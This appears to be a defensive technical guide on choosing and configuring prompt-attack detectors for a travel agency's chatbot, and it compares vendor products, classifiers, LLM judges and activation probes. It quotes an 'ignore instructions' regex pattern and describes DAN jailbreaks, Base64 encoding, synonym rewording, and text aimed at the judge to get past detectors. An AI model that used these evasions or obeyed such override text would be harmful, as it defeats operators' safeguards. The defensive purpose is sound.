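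Prompt Shields gives a yes-or-no answer, and Microsoft lists adjustable severity levels only for content such as violence and hate. The agency can decide what to do with an alarm, but it can't make the detector less sensitive, which would reduce alarms but miss more attacks. Microsoft suggests looking at which kinds of attack cause false alarms and considering whether to exempt trusted sources from the document check. An exemption is risky if outsiders can write to the trusted source, as they can to a shared mailbox.

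AWS also has an interface that returns a score and lets the application set the threshold. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes how programmers can call it before or after the model or a tool runs. The API gives separate scores for jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage, which is an attempt to extract the system prompt. The scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.7 has the same effect as one of 0.8. AWS says the score measures how strongly the text matches the category, not how certain the detector is, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of an attack. In its example, a request to discard all instructions and reveal the system prompt scores 0.8 for both jailbreak and leakage.

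Length limits matter mainly for documents, since even the longer kinds of DAN prompt would usually fit within Prompt Shields' limit of 10,000 characters (roughly 2,500 tokens). Google raised Model Armor's limit for detecting prompt attacks from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 that July and 65,536 in August 2026. But Model Armor still checks each prompt separately, without the earlier conversation. If a customer sets up a character in one message and claims in another that the character is free from the rules, Model Armor never checks the two messages together. It also does not decode encoded text, whereas Microsoft lists encoding among the attacks that Prompt Shields recognises.

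A travel agency should also check which languages a detector covers. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* lists eight languages on which the company trained and tested its detector: Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Google has tested its prompt-attack filter on those eight and Korean. Both companies say their detectors may work less well in other languages. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* compares Bedrock's two versions. The Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. The Standard tier supports many more languages but may send requests to another AWS region for processing, which could be a problem for a company that has promised to keep customers' data in one country.

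The detector may change after the agency tests it. Model Armor customers can choose a numbered version of the filter or an alias such as "Stable". In September 2026, Google Cloud automatically moved most customers on the Stable alias to version 3 and set 17 December as the retirement date for versions 1 and 2 in most regions. Choosing a numbered version gives the agency time to test the next one, but only until the chosen version is retired.

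Lakera Guard can screen users' messages, reference documents and the model's output. Lakera says it can also screen tool results and tool descriptions, the short texts that describe each tool to the model. Tool descriptions are worth checking because the model reads them before it fetches anything. Lakera Guard usually returns a single true-or-false flag, but an application can request a breakdown showing which guardrails found a threat. API Evangelist also lists five confidence levels, which Lakera provides for later analysis.

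Lakera's product is now called Check Point AI Guardrails in the company's documentation, after a larger security vendor, but the service still runs at Lakera's own address. Buyers may therefore see the same detector under both names, and should ask which version was tested when a test uses the older name.

Cisco AI Defense can run at several of the points that the travel agency's request passes through. Cisco's *AI Defense Inspection API* lists three routes: calls from the application, an AI gateway, and Cisco's network security product Multicloud Defense. Cisco classifies role-play prompts that hide an inappropriate request as "Fictionalization", and prompts that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions as "Instruction Injection". A DAN prompt can fit both classes. The application may receive a broader label, however, because TrueFoundry, which connects Cisco's service to its own gateway,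 lists labels such as "SECURITY_VIOLATION". The agency would need more detail to count DAN attempts separately from other attacks.

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding checks around a model. It can call outside detectors, including Cisco's, so a company that uses it still has to choose a detector and decide which texts to send it.

### After an alarm

Detectors often leave the blocking to other software. Even in Google Cloud's "inspect and block" setting, the calling service is responsible for stopping the request. If the agency's software doesn't act on the detector's result, the attack gets through. The agency therefore has to test both whether the detector flags an attack and what its assistant does next.

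Blocking suits a clear DAN prompt, but a false alarm would turn away the customer with a genuine complaint about her hotel bill. Google advises companies to log alarms at first without blocking anything, so they can see how often the detector would interrupt ordinary users. In Model Armor, this works only if the company has switched on Google's logging service. Lakera's equivalent is Detect mode. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint* explains that the main flag is always false in this mode, whatever the guardrails find, so an engineer who looked only at that flag during a trial might conclude that there had been no attacks.

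Microsoft's "annotate" setting, which reports an attack without blocking it, is available for models but not for agents. The agency therefore couldn't use it to test Prompt Shields on a refund assistant it had built as a Foundry agent. The agency could instead replay old conversations through the detector, though this wouldn't show how customers react to a block.

An application can respond to a flagged prompt in several ways between blocking it and only logging it. In one of AWS's examples, the application blocks text that scores 0.8 or more, sends text that scores from 0.4 up to 0.8 to a person for review, and logs the rest. AWS suggests that a financial company might block at 0.4 and a creative-writing tool only at 0.8. These scores are for harmful content, but prompt attacks are scored on the same scale. In a Microsoft example, a customer-service chatbot redirects a flagged query to a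 human agent. This is probably the best response to an uncertain alarm for the travel agency, as long as such alarms are few enough for staff to answer the queries quickly.

Asking the customer for confirmation works well against attacks by other people, but badly when the customer is the attacker. If an instruction in the hotel's web page makes the assistant try to change her bank details, she can refuse the change because she never asked for it. But if she has used a DAN prompt to obtain a refund she isn't owed, she will confirm it, so the confirmation has to come from an employee. For large refunds, the agency could require an employee's approval even when there is no alarm, which would also cover attacks the detector misses.

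Removing only the suspect text from a document preserves the rest, which may be useful, but this is hard because the software has to know where the attack begins and ends. AWS's score-based interface returns character positions for personal data, so an application can cut out a phone number, but AWS's *GuardrailChecksPromptAttackResultEntry* lists only a category and a score for a prompt attack. AWS's sample code for tool results replaces the entire result with a notice that a guardrail blocked it. In the agency's case, this would remove the hotel's terms along with the planted instruction, and an employee would have to look up the terms.

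Microsoft also offers Spotlighting, which marks documents as less trustworthy without removing anything. It encodes the document's text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The encoding makes documents longer and more expensive to process, and the model's replies sometimes mention it, which can confuse users. Spotlighting is still in preview and doesn't work with agents, which are especially exposed to attacks in documents.

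### When the detector gives no answer

A detector can fail because of a network fault, a wrong password or too much traffic. The company must decide in advance whether requests should then stop (failing closed) or continue unchecked (failing open). According to NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*, NeMo Guardrails blocks content by default when Cisco's detector fails, but the operator can choose to let it through. If the access key is missing, NeMo Guardrails always blocks the content. API7's gateway also fails closed by default, and its example uses a time limit of three seconds for each call.

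Some detector failures look like ordinary results. When a text exceeds Model Armor's length limit and the filter finds nothing malicious, Model Armor returns a label for skipped detection. In September 2025, Google also set a 4 MB file limit, and Model Armor automatically skips larger files. If the agency's software accepts everything that doesn't raise an alarm, it will accept these texts and files too. Prompt Shields returns an error when a text is too long or requests arrive too quickly, so a busy holiday weekend could trigger the same emergency rule as a broken connection. API7's gateway avoids the length problem by splitting long text and checking every piece, but an attack that spans a split reaches the detector in two parts.

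A detector may also keep running with the wrong settings. A guardrail that Cisco documents loads its rules from files and uses built-in defaults if a file is missing or damaged. This is safer than having no rules, but the agency would lose its own exceptions and might suddenly see more false alarms. The agency should get a warning when this happens, because the detector will still appear to be working normally.

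Whether the assistant should fail open or fail closed depends on what it is being asked to do. If the detector is down, the agency can probably let the assistant answer questions about luggage allowances, since the worst likely result of a DAN prompt is an embarrassing reply. The agency should not let it pay refunds based on an unchecked web page. The assistant could keep answering simple questions with its tools switched off, and pass the customer with the hotel bill to an employee.

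## Choosing a detector that reads the prompt's text

The simplest detectors use only the text of a prompt. They don't use a large language model to judge the prompt or need access to the chatbot's internals, so a company can run them on its own servers in front of any chatbot. Engineers can write rules that match known phrases, compare each new prompt with a store of past attacks, or train a small classifier on labelled examples.

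All of these methods depend on attackers repeating themselves, which DAN users often do. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025), a paper on Meta's open-source guardrail toolkit, describes common jailbreak techniques as explicit, repetitive and rich in patterns. It finds their wording more regular than that of attacks that quietly redirect an agent to a new task.

Some families of DAN-style prompts are more repetitive than others. Shen and colleagues scored each family on how closely its prompts are linked by similar wording, with higher scores meaning closer links. The "Advanced" family scored 0.878, the "Basic" family, which includes the original DAN, 0.686, and "Anarchy" 0.561. A detector given a few "Advanced" prompts as examples should therefore recognise most of the others in that family, but a few "Anarchy" prompts would be less useful for recognising the rest.

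### Rules and patterns

A rule-based detector first cleans up the text. It converts capitals to lower case, replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters, and removes invisible characters and extra spaces, so that one rule covers many spellings. It then looks for encoded passages and decodes them. Finally it compares the result with a list of patterns, usually written as regular expressions, a notation for describing sets of similar strings. For example:

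`(ignore|disregard|forget).{0,40}(instructions|rules)`

This pattern matches any of the three verbs followed within 40 characters by "instructions" or "rules". It covers hundreds of versions of the best-known override, but it also matches a hotel guest's request to ignore the parking instructions in her last email.

Collections of old jailbreak prompts are a good source of rules. Shen and colleagues listed the ten most distinctive terms in each large family of prompts, and nearly all the terms for the "Advanced" family are variations on "developer mode". A rule for that phrase would probably catch much of the family. It would suit a travel agency much better than a phone company, because phone customers may ask how to switch on developer mode, while travel customers have little reason to mention it.

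Rules are also quick to change. LlamaFirewall lets any developer who can write a regular expression add a scanner, so an engineer who sees a new prompt spreading on Reddit can block its exact wording the same day. The detector can log which rule matched, which makes false alarms easy to explain and fix.

The decoding step matters because encoded text contains none of the phrases in the rules. Base64, for example, writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on 100 harmful prompts in Base64. The detector caught all 100 when it decoded them first and only 7 when it didn't. Without decoding, the average score fell from 0.63 to 0.09, well below the detector's threshold of 0.25.

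This is good evidence for decoding but not for phrase matching, because Reflex-Guard uses a trained classifier to judge the cleaned-up text. The sample is also small, so even after 100 successes in a row, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. A separate test also supports decoding. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardrailAgent* that the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier with no decoding step, caught none of their Base64 attacks.

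A decoder helps only with encodings that its programmers expected. Reflex-Guard decodes Base64, but its clean-up step handles neither of the two other encodings that Ahmed and colleagues say attackers use. The programmers must also decide which text to decode. The formula in the Reflex-Guard paper matches any four consecutive characters that could belong to Base64, so it matches the word "hotel". A practical version would have to require a longer run of characters and check that the decoded result is readable.

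Rules need almost no computing power. Reflex-Guard's clean-up takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per request, and matching a few hundred phrases on an ordinary processor should also be very fast. Most of the effort is the time engineers spend writing rules, testing them and removing those that cause trouble.

Phrase-matching rules typically fail on paraphrases. A rule for "ignore your instructions" misses the same order in different words or in Portuguese, and a prompt that uses a story to hide its claim that the model is exempt from its rules may contain no listed phrase. Engineers can add a rule for each new version, but they will always be behind the latest ones, and every broad rule will match more innocent messages.

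### Similarity to known attacks

A similarity detector can recognise a reworded attack if the meaning stays close to one it has stored. It uses an embedding model, a program that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The embedding model in Reflex-Guard has 33 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot. The model computes a vector for every token in a prompt and averages them into a single vector of 384 numbers.

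The company first runs its collection of past attacks through the embedding model and stores the vectors. When a new prompt arrives, the detector computes its vector *u* and compares it with each stored vector *v* by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by their lengths, so only their directions affect the similarity. Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. If the highest similarity to any stored attack exceeds the threshold, the detector flags the prompt.

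Suppose an embedding model produced only three numbers per prompt, and the store held one DAN prompt with the vector (2, 3, 6). The length of this vector is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. Two new prompts arrive. One is a near-copy of the DAN prompt with a new name for the character, and its vector is (3, 2, 6). The other is a harmless request to describe Lisbon in the voice of a pirate, with the vector (6, 2, 3). Both of these vectors also have length 7, so the calculation is short:

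| New prompt | Products added up | Similarity | Result at a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of DAN | 6 + 6 + 36 = 48 | 48/49 ≈ 0.98 | Flagged |
| Pirate's guide to Lisbon | 12 + 6 + 18 = 36 | 36/49 ≈ 0.73 | Allowed |

The method works well here because the near-copy changed so little. If a third user rewrote the DAN prompt from scratch as a short story, the embedding model might give it the vector (6, 3, 2). Its similarity to the stored prompt would be 33/49, or about 0.67, which is lower than the pirate prompt's, so a threshold low enough to catch the story would also flag the pirate prompt. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic, since most of Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks were close in meaning to innocent role-play.

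Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent runs several checks, starting with a similarity search. It searches about 2,400 stored prompts from three public collections, including the one by Shen and colleagues, and computes a score from the three entries most similar to the new prompt. If the score is too low to raise an alarm, a language model compares the prompt with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks. A further check examines the chatbot's reply.

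The whole system caught every attack based on AIM and DevMode, two fixed templates that tell the model to play an unrestricted character or to enter a fictitious developer mode. But PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to keep rewriting an attack until it works, sometimes got past it. Across three target models, it caught 70% to 77% of the PAIR attacks and 78% to 91% of the TAP attacks.

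The perfect scores alone can't show that similarity search has an advantage, though Chang and colleagues take them as a sign of one. AIM and DevMode come from the same collection that supplied part of the store, so the system was partly recognising prompts it already had. The later checks may also have caught some of the attacks. The first version of Prompt Guard, which has no store, caught every AIM and DevMode prompt too, so fixed templates are easy for more than one kind of detector to catch.

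A second experiment is more convincing. Chang and colleagues started GuardrailAgent without any outside material and added an attack to the store whenever the input check missed it but the output check caught it. Detection of AIM and DevMode rose to nearly 100% after a few examples. Detection of PAIR and TAP improved much less, because their repeated rewriting makes each prompt different in meaning from the last. On a mixture of all the attacks, the input check's detection rate rose from about 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. A company that sees the same prompts repeatedly could therefore build a useful store from its own logs, if something else catches the first copy.

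The researchers also tested whether swapping in synonyms would get an attack past the search. They had a language model reword 1,440 jailbreaks this way, for up to 20 rounds, until the similarity score fell below the threshold. Of these, 232 (16.1%) got past the search, and the language-model check caught all but 48 of those. In the end, 20 worked on the target model, fewer than among the original prompts, probably because the new wording had broken some of the attacks. Swapping synonyms is a fairly mild test, however, because a person who understands why a prompt works can keep the idea and change everything else, as in the short-story example.

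Similarity search also inherits any mistakes in the store. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, and Chang and colleagues show two of these false alarms with the stored prompts they matched. A request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a prompt asking for a travel itinerary with a budget and safety advice. A request from a software engineer teaching interns matched a prompt for a "Coding Mentor". Both stored prompts come from the DAN collection, but the printed extracts look as harmless as the new requests. The most likely explanation is that users had tagged ordinary prompts as jailbreaks. A travel agency that loaded this collection without checking it might flag ordinary customer questions about holidays.

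When an embedding model averages over all the tokens in a long text, such as a hotel contract, a two-line instruction in that text has little influence on the resulting vector. The detector should therefore compare documents passage by passage.

A modern processor can do the search in about a millisecond, because comparing a prompt with 2,400 vectors of 384 numbers takes fewer than a million multiplications. Most of the delay comes from computing the new prompt's vector, which took Reflex-Guard about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor. GuardrailAgent's input checks take 6.8 seconds and cost about $0.006 per prompt because they call a language model several times. A company that wants only the similarity search can avoid those calls.

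### Trained classifiers

A similarity detector compares prompts only with known attacks. A trained classifier also learns from harmless examples, which can help it distinguish a DAN prompt from a request to play a pirate. Ahmed and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison, because they tested both approaches on the same vectors. One of their detectors labelled each prompt according to its five nearest neighbours among labelled examples, and it caught 86.0% of the harmful prompts. Their best trained classifier caught 95.9%. Of the seven detectors, the nearest-neighbour one had the smallest share of false alarms among the prompts it flagged, so part of the difference may come from how readily each detector flags a prompt.

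Many dedicated attack detectors also train the part that reads the text. They start from an encoder, a small language model that processes a whole text at once and produces vectors rather than replies. A popular choice is DeBERTa, a family of open-source encoders from Microsoft that have already learned a good deal about language from ordinary text. Engineers add a final layer that turns the encoder's output into two raw scores, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", and then fine-tune the encoder on labelled prompts.

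Meta's Prompt Guard 2 follows this design and comes in two sizes, 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger version's model card, *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, lists harmless training data that includes web text, user prompts and ordinary instructions for language models. The malicious data comes from public sets of injections and jailbreaks, artificial injections that Meta generated, and attacks from its tests of earlier versions. Meta also changed how the model splits text into tokens, so that extra spaces and broken-up words disrupt it less.

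If the raw scores are *b* for benign and *m* for malicious, the classifier's output is

$$p = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{b}+e^{m}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m-b)}}.$$

This is a number between 0 and 1. Equal raw scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for "malicious" gives 0.88. Calling *p* the probability of an attack, as people often do, is accurate only if attacks are about as common in live use as they were in training. Slightly more than half of Reflex-Guard's training examples were harmful, a much higher share than a travel agency's chatbot would normally receive.

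Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt. An attack that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Training therefore changes the model most in response to its confident mistakes.

Meta adds a penalty based on energy, which in its standard form is −ln(eᵇ + eᵐ). Two harmless prompts can have the same *p* but very different energies. Raw scores of 8 and 1 give an energy of about −8, and scores of 3 and −4 give about −3, but *p* is 0.0009 for both because each pair differs by 7. Meta's penalty applies to strongly negative energies on harmless prompts, so it favours the second pair. The aim is to keep the model from overfitting to the harmless texts in its training set, which could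 make it misclassify other kinds of harmless text.

In Meta's own test, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 88.7% for the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model and 97.5% for the larger one. The larger model's AUC was 0.998, only slightly above the first version's 0.987. Meta credits the new loss function for the improvement, but it also enlarged the training data and narrowed the detector's task, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the loss function contributed. The test set is also private. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that Prompt Guard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks in other data.

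Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. It should flag such an attempt even when the request is harmless or the attack would fail, but it isn't meant to find planted instructions worded as ordinary requests. The first Prompt Guard was also meant to detect text that might redirect an agent to a new goal. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that this produced too many false alarms, because the detector had no information about what the user wanted or what the application was for.

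Trained classifiers are fast enough for most chatbots. Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 19.3 for the smaller one, using 512 tokens of text on a powerful data-centre graphics processor. Both can also run on an ordinary processor. Training costs more, mainly because someone has to collect and label the examples, but a company can avoid most of that work by downloading Prompt Guard 2. Meta recommends further fine-tuning on the application's own data. The smaller model is a better fit for services that receive mostly English text.

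The typical failure is to miss an attack that resembles the harmless examples more than the malicious ones. Ahmed and colleagues tried 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a method that breaks up a harmful request and places the parts in a harmless-looking frame, such as a research question. Reflex-Guard caught none of them at its usual threshold of 0.25. It caught all 60 at 0.03, supposedly without flagging any of the 2,000 harmless test prompts. That last claim is doubtful, because the paper reports that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027 but also that nearly one in 20 of the same classifier's alarms at 0.25 was false. Both can't be true of the same prompts. A company shouldn't lower its threshold that far without testing it on its own traffic.

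### Fitting a long prompt into the window

An encoder can process only a limited amount of text at once. Meta's current documentation gives a window of 512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2 and recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The "Basic" DAN prompts average 426 tokens and usually fit in this window, but the "Advanced" prompts average 934 tokens and are usually too long.

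If the software simply cuts a 934-token prompt off at the limit, the detector never receives the last 422 tokens, or 45% of the text. To check the whole prompt, the software has to split it, and it can do so with or without an overlap:

| Method | First segment | Second segment | Third segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Tokens 1–512 | Tokens 513–934 | None needed |
| Overlap of 128 tokens | Tokens 1–512 | Tokens 385–896 | Tokens 769–934 |

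The overlap helps when an important passage falls on the cut. Suppose the user assigns the character at token 500 and claims the exemption at token 530. Without an overlap, the two parts land in separate segments, and either segment might pass as harmless. With an overlap, the second segment contains both. If the parts are more than 512 tokens apart, no segment can contain both, even with an overlap.

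The software then flags the prompt if any segment scores above the threshold. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because a long harmless opening could hide an attack at the end. But checking each segment separately gives a long prompt more chances to cause a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, it could wrongly flag up to 3% of harmless prompts with three segments.

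Splitting also takes more computing. The larger Prompt Guard 2 takes about 277 milliseconds to check three full segments one after another, though scanning them in parallel is faster. The token counts are approximate because each model's tokenizer divides text differently, and an encoder usually reserves two places in the window for special markers. Programmers should count tokens with the detector's own tokenizer.

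### Vocabulary and intent

A classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless prompts in its training data, which may have little to do with the user's intent. For example, a travel agency might train a detector on old DAN prompts and its customers' booking questions. Words such as "character", "policy" and "OpenAI" appear in many of the attacks and almost none of the bookings, so the classifier can do very well on these examples by looking for those words. It may then flag a novelist who asks for help with a robot character, and miss a customer who gets around the refund policy with a prompt worded like an ordinary complaint.

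Fomin, of the security company Zenity, looked for this kind of shortcut in a benchmark of 18 datasets. Several contained only attacks and several only harmless text, so any feature that identified one of those datasets also revealed whether the prompt was an attack. A simple classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. Of the 50 features that mattered most for detecting attacks, 28% in one language model and 44% in another depended on particular datasets being in the training data.

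Fomin measured these features inside large language models, and the shares could differ in a text encoder such as Prompt Guard 2. Removing the 14 shortcuts he found in one model changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features took their place. So the experiment shows that shortcuts are common but doesn't prove that they cause a detector's mistakes. Fomin also found that, in ordinary text embeddings, prompts from the same dataset were more similar to one another than to prompts from other datasets, so the problem still applies to encoders, which could use the same clues.

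Fomin also tested two prompt-injection detectors, from ProtectAI and Deepset, which both use the same version of DeBERTa. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, which would make it useless for a customer-service chatbot. Since the encoder is the same, the difference most likely comes from the companies' training data, labels and thresholds. Buyers can therefore learn very little about how a product will behave from seeing "based on DeBERTa" on its product page.

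The best protection against shortcuts is to collect harmless messages that resemble attacks, as well as disguised attacks. A travel agency's training set could include customers who ask for a pirate's guide to Lisbon or tell the assistant to ignore their last email, and staged attacks written as polite complaints about hotel bills. If the word "ignore" appears equally often in harmless messages and attacks, the classifier has to use something else to tell them apart, though it still may not learn to recognize intent.

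Prompt Guard 2 also appears to detect attacks largely by their resemblance to known ones. In the model card, Meta attributes the high detection rate to the model reliably giving its highest scores to prompts similar to known injections, even on unfamiliar data. This makes it a good defence against the copied and lightly edited prompts that most DAN users send, but it has more trouble catching new kinds of attack.

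### Combining the methods

The methods work well together because they need different amounts of computation and make different mistakes. LlamaFirewall, a framework Meta uses in its own products, can combine them. Developers choose the scanners, decide which messages each one checks, and set what happens when a scanner flags a message. Prompt Guard 2 can check what users type and what tools return, while regular-expression scanners cover phrases that matter to one application. If Prompt Guard 2 flags a web page, for example, LlamaFirewall can drop the page before the agent's model reads it. Other scanners check the agent's reasoning and any code it writes.

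Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks in which an agent may encounter planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks the agent completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Meta reports that a stricter setting, which reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, cut successful attacks by 81.2%, compared with 22.2% for ProtectAI's detector and 13.5% for Deepset's. Meta ran these tests on its own product. The 7.5% result also came from recordings of a single type of attack, so nobody was adjusting the wording to get past the detector.

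The travel agency could sensibly start with a clean-up and decoding step, a short list of rules for phrases its customers rarely use, and a small trained classifier. The rules can run before the classifier because they take almost no time, but a message that matches none of them should still go to the classifier. The agency could add a similarity store once its logs contain recurring attacks that the classifier keeps missing. An employee should read each prompt before it goes into the store, so that a customer's itinerary request isn't stored as an attack.

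## Choosing a detector that uses a language model's own judgement or internal state

A text classifier such as Prompt Guard 2 has trouble with attacks that don't resemble its training data. A large language model is trained on far more text, so it may recognise a DAN prompt rewritten as a bedtime story. A company can use this ability by asking a second model whether the prompt is a jailbreak, training a small classifier on a model's internal activations, or checking the model's answer before the user receives it.

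### A second model as judge

The judge is a language model that receives a written policy and the text to check, and returns a verdict. Because the policy is ordinary prose, the company can change it in minutes without retraining the model. For example, a travel agency's policy could let customers request a guide to Lisbon in a pirate's voice but prohibit requests for a pirate character that ignores the refund rules.

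*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that Singapore's government technology agency runs in front of public service chatbots. Its instructions tell the model to set aside any fictional, academic or programming frame and find the underlying request. The model then categorises the request, for example as a formatting instruction, a factual question or an attempt to bypass the rules, and rates the possible harm. It then challenges its own draft, for example by considering whether a prompt it flagged could be a legitimate but bluntly worded instruction, before giving a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. Unlike Model Armor, the judge receives the whole conversation, so it can catch an attack spread over several messages.

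Le and colleagues tested this judge with several models on 929 prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from real chatbot traffic and included many that resemble attacks. A language model wrote the 159 attacks and refined them over repeated attempts. The paper reports precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and the false positive rates below follow from it:

| Detector | Delay | Detection rate | False positive rate |
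|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (text classifier) | 0.04 s | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI (text classifier) | 0.04 s | 39.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI model trained to apply a written policy) | 0.53 s | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 s | 86.8% | 3.9% |
| Judge using GPT-5.1 | 4.04 s | 78.6% | 0.4% |
| Judge using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 s | 89.3% | 3.6% |

The gap is large, but the test favours the judges. Many of the attacks disguise a harmful request as research or fiction, whereas Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect explicit attempts to override instructions. The dataset is also private, and the team behind it wrote the judge's instructions. The figures for Amazon's prompt-attack filter imply that it flagged 37% of the attacks and nearly every harmless prompt. That is far worse than guessing and looks like a set-up error, so the figures are of little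 use for assessing the product.

More elaborate judging didn't reliably help. Le and colleagues found that turning on built-in reasoning lowered every tested model's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate. Combining GPT-5.1 with a smaller model raised F1 from 0.880 to 0.896, but every combination of four judges did worse than the best three of its members. *CourtGuard* (2025), which divides the judging among several model agents, scored lower than a single direct prompt on one public benchmark with every model tested.

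### The judge's instructions and its threshold

A judge's results depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, four different sets of instructions and tested each set on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect injections and harmless text.

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
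| Mention of indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Role of "security analyst" | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The "security analyst" version caught most attacks largely because it flagged so much. It flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, so a company couldn't use it to screen incoming email. Fomin also tried a fifth version that told the model to reason step by step, but on attacks the model always ran out of space before reaching a usable verdict.

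Instructions still matter for newer models, although a stronger model may be less sensitive to wording than Llama-3.1-8B, which dates from 2024. Le and colleagues compared their instructions with the jailbreak check in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which asks for a verdict without the intermediate steps. Their instructions scored higher on every model tested. A buyer should therefore treat the instructions as part of the product, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the instructions or the model.

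A judge that answers only yes or no has one detection rate and one false positive rate, so an operator who finds 18.9% false positives too high has no threshold to raise. The operator can only rewrite the judge's instructions, and the effect is hard to predict. In Fomin's test, mentioning indirect injection raised detection and lowered false alarms, while the analyst role raised both detection and false alarms.

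Asking the model for a confidence level helps a little. Le and colleagues convert the verdict and its confidence into six scores, from 0 for "safe, high confidence" to 1 for "attack, high confidence". Suppose that 0.4% of harmless prompts score 1.0 and another 3% score 0.8. An operator who can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% has to choose between 0.4% and 3.4%, because no threshold gives a rate in between. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested Claude models as judges of legal contracts in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, and found the confidence levels too coarse to set a false positive rate of 1%.

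A finer score is available from the model's calculations. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the instructions ask whether the text is an attack, the software can compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.27 and "No" has 0.63, the score is 0.30. The judge would answer "No", but an operator with a threshold of 0.25 would still flag the prompt. *SelfGrader* (2026) similarly computes a continuous safety score from token scores. The method works only where the model's supplier gives customers these probabilities.

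### Text aimed at the judge

The judge has the same weakness as the model it protects, because the text it checks may contain instructions addressed to the judge.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested a judge built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 210 malicious inputs, with and without a short added passage telling the classifier that the content was safe. The passage raised the judge's miss rate from 70.8% to 80.9%. The judge missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed. The same passage made two text classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI's detector, catch more than 100 additional attacks each and miss no new ones.

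The classifiers did better because the added passage was full of commands and looked like an attack. Biswas calls the improvement a side effect, and it doesn't mean that the classifiers understood the passage. The judge's miss rate rose modestly, but this came from one fixed passage that nobody had tuned against this judge, so a persistent attacker could probably raise it further.

A company can limit the harm from a manipulated judge by giving it no tools and accepting only a verdict in a fixed format. The judge could still let an attack through, but it couldn't issue a refund itself. Running a text classifier alongside the judge also makes sense, since the same passage had opposite effects on the two in Biswas's test.

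### Reading the model's internal state

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal numbers instead of its written answer. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a vector for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A token's vector depends on that token and the ones before it, so a vector can reflect the user's whole message only from the message's last token onward.

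The software copies the vector *h* at that token, usually from one of the later layers, and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *c* is a constant. This is a logistic regression. Engineers run labelled attacks and harmless prompts through the model, store the vectors, and fit *w* and *c* so that attacks get high values of *p*. The language model doesn't change. For example, if *h* has only two numbers, (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and *c* = −1, then the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and *p* is 0.82. Because *p* varies continuously, the operator can set the threshold almost anywhere.

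Engineers hope that differently worded requests for the same thing will produce similar vectors once the model has processed the whole message, but results depend on which token they take the vector from. On one set of email attacks, Fomin's probe detected 71% using the last token of the user's message, but only 29% using the final formatting token, four places later. On a set of openly harmful requests, the formatting token worked better, detecting 65% compared with 43% for the last token of the user's message.

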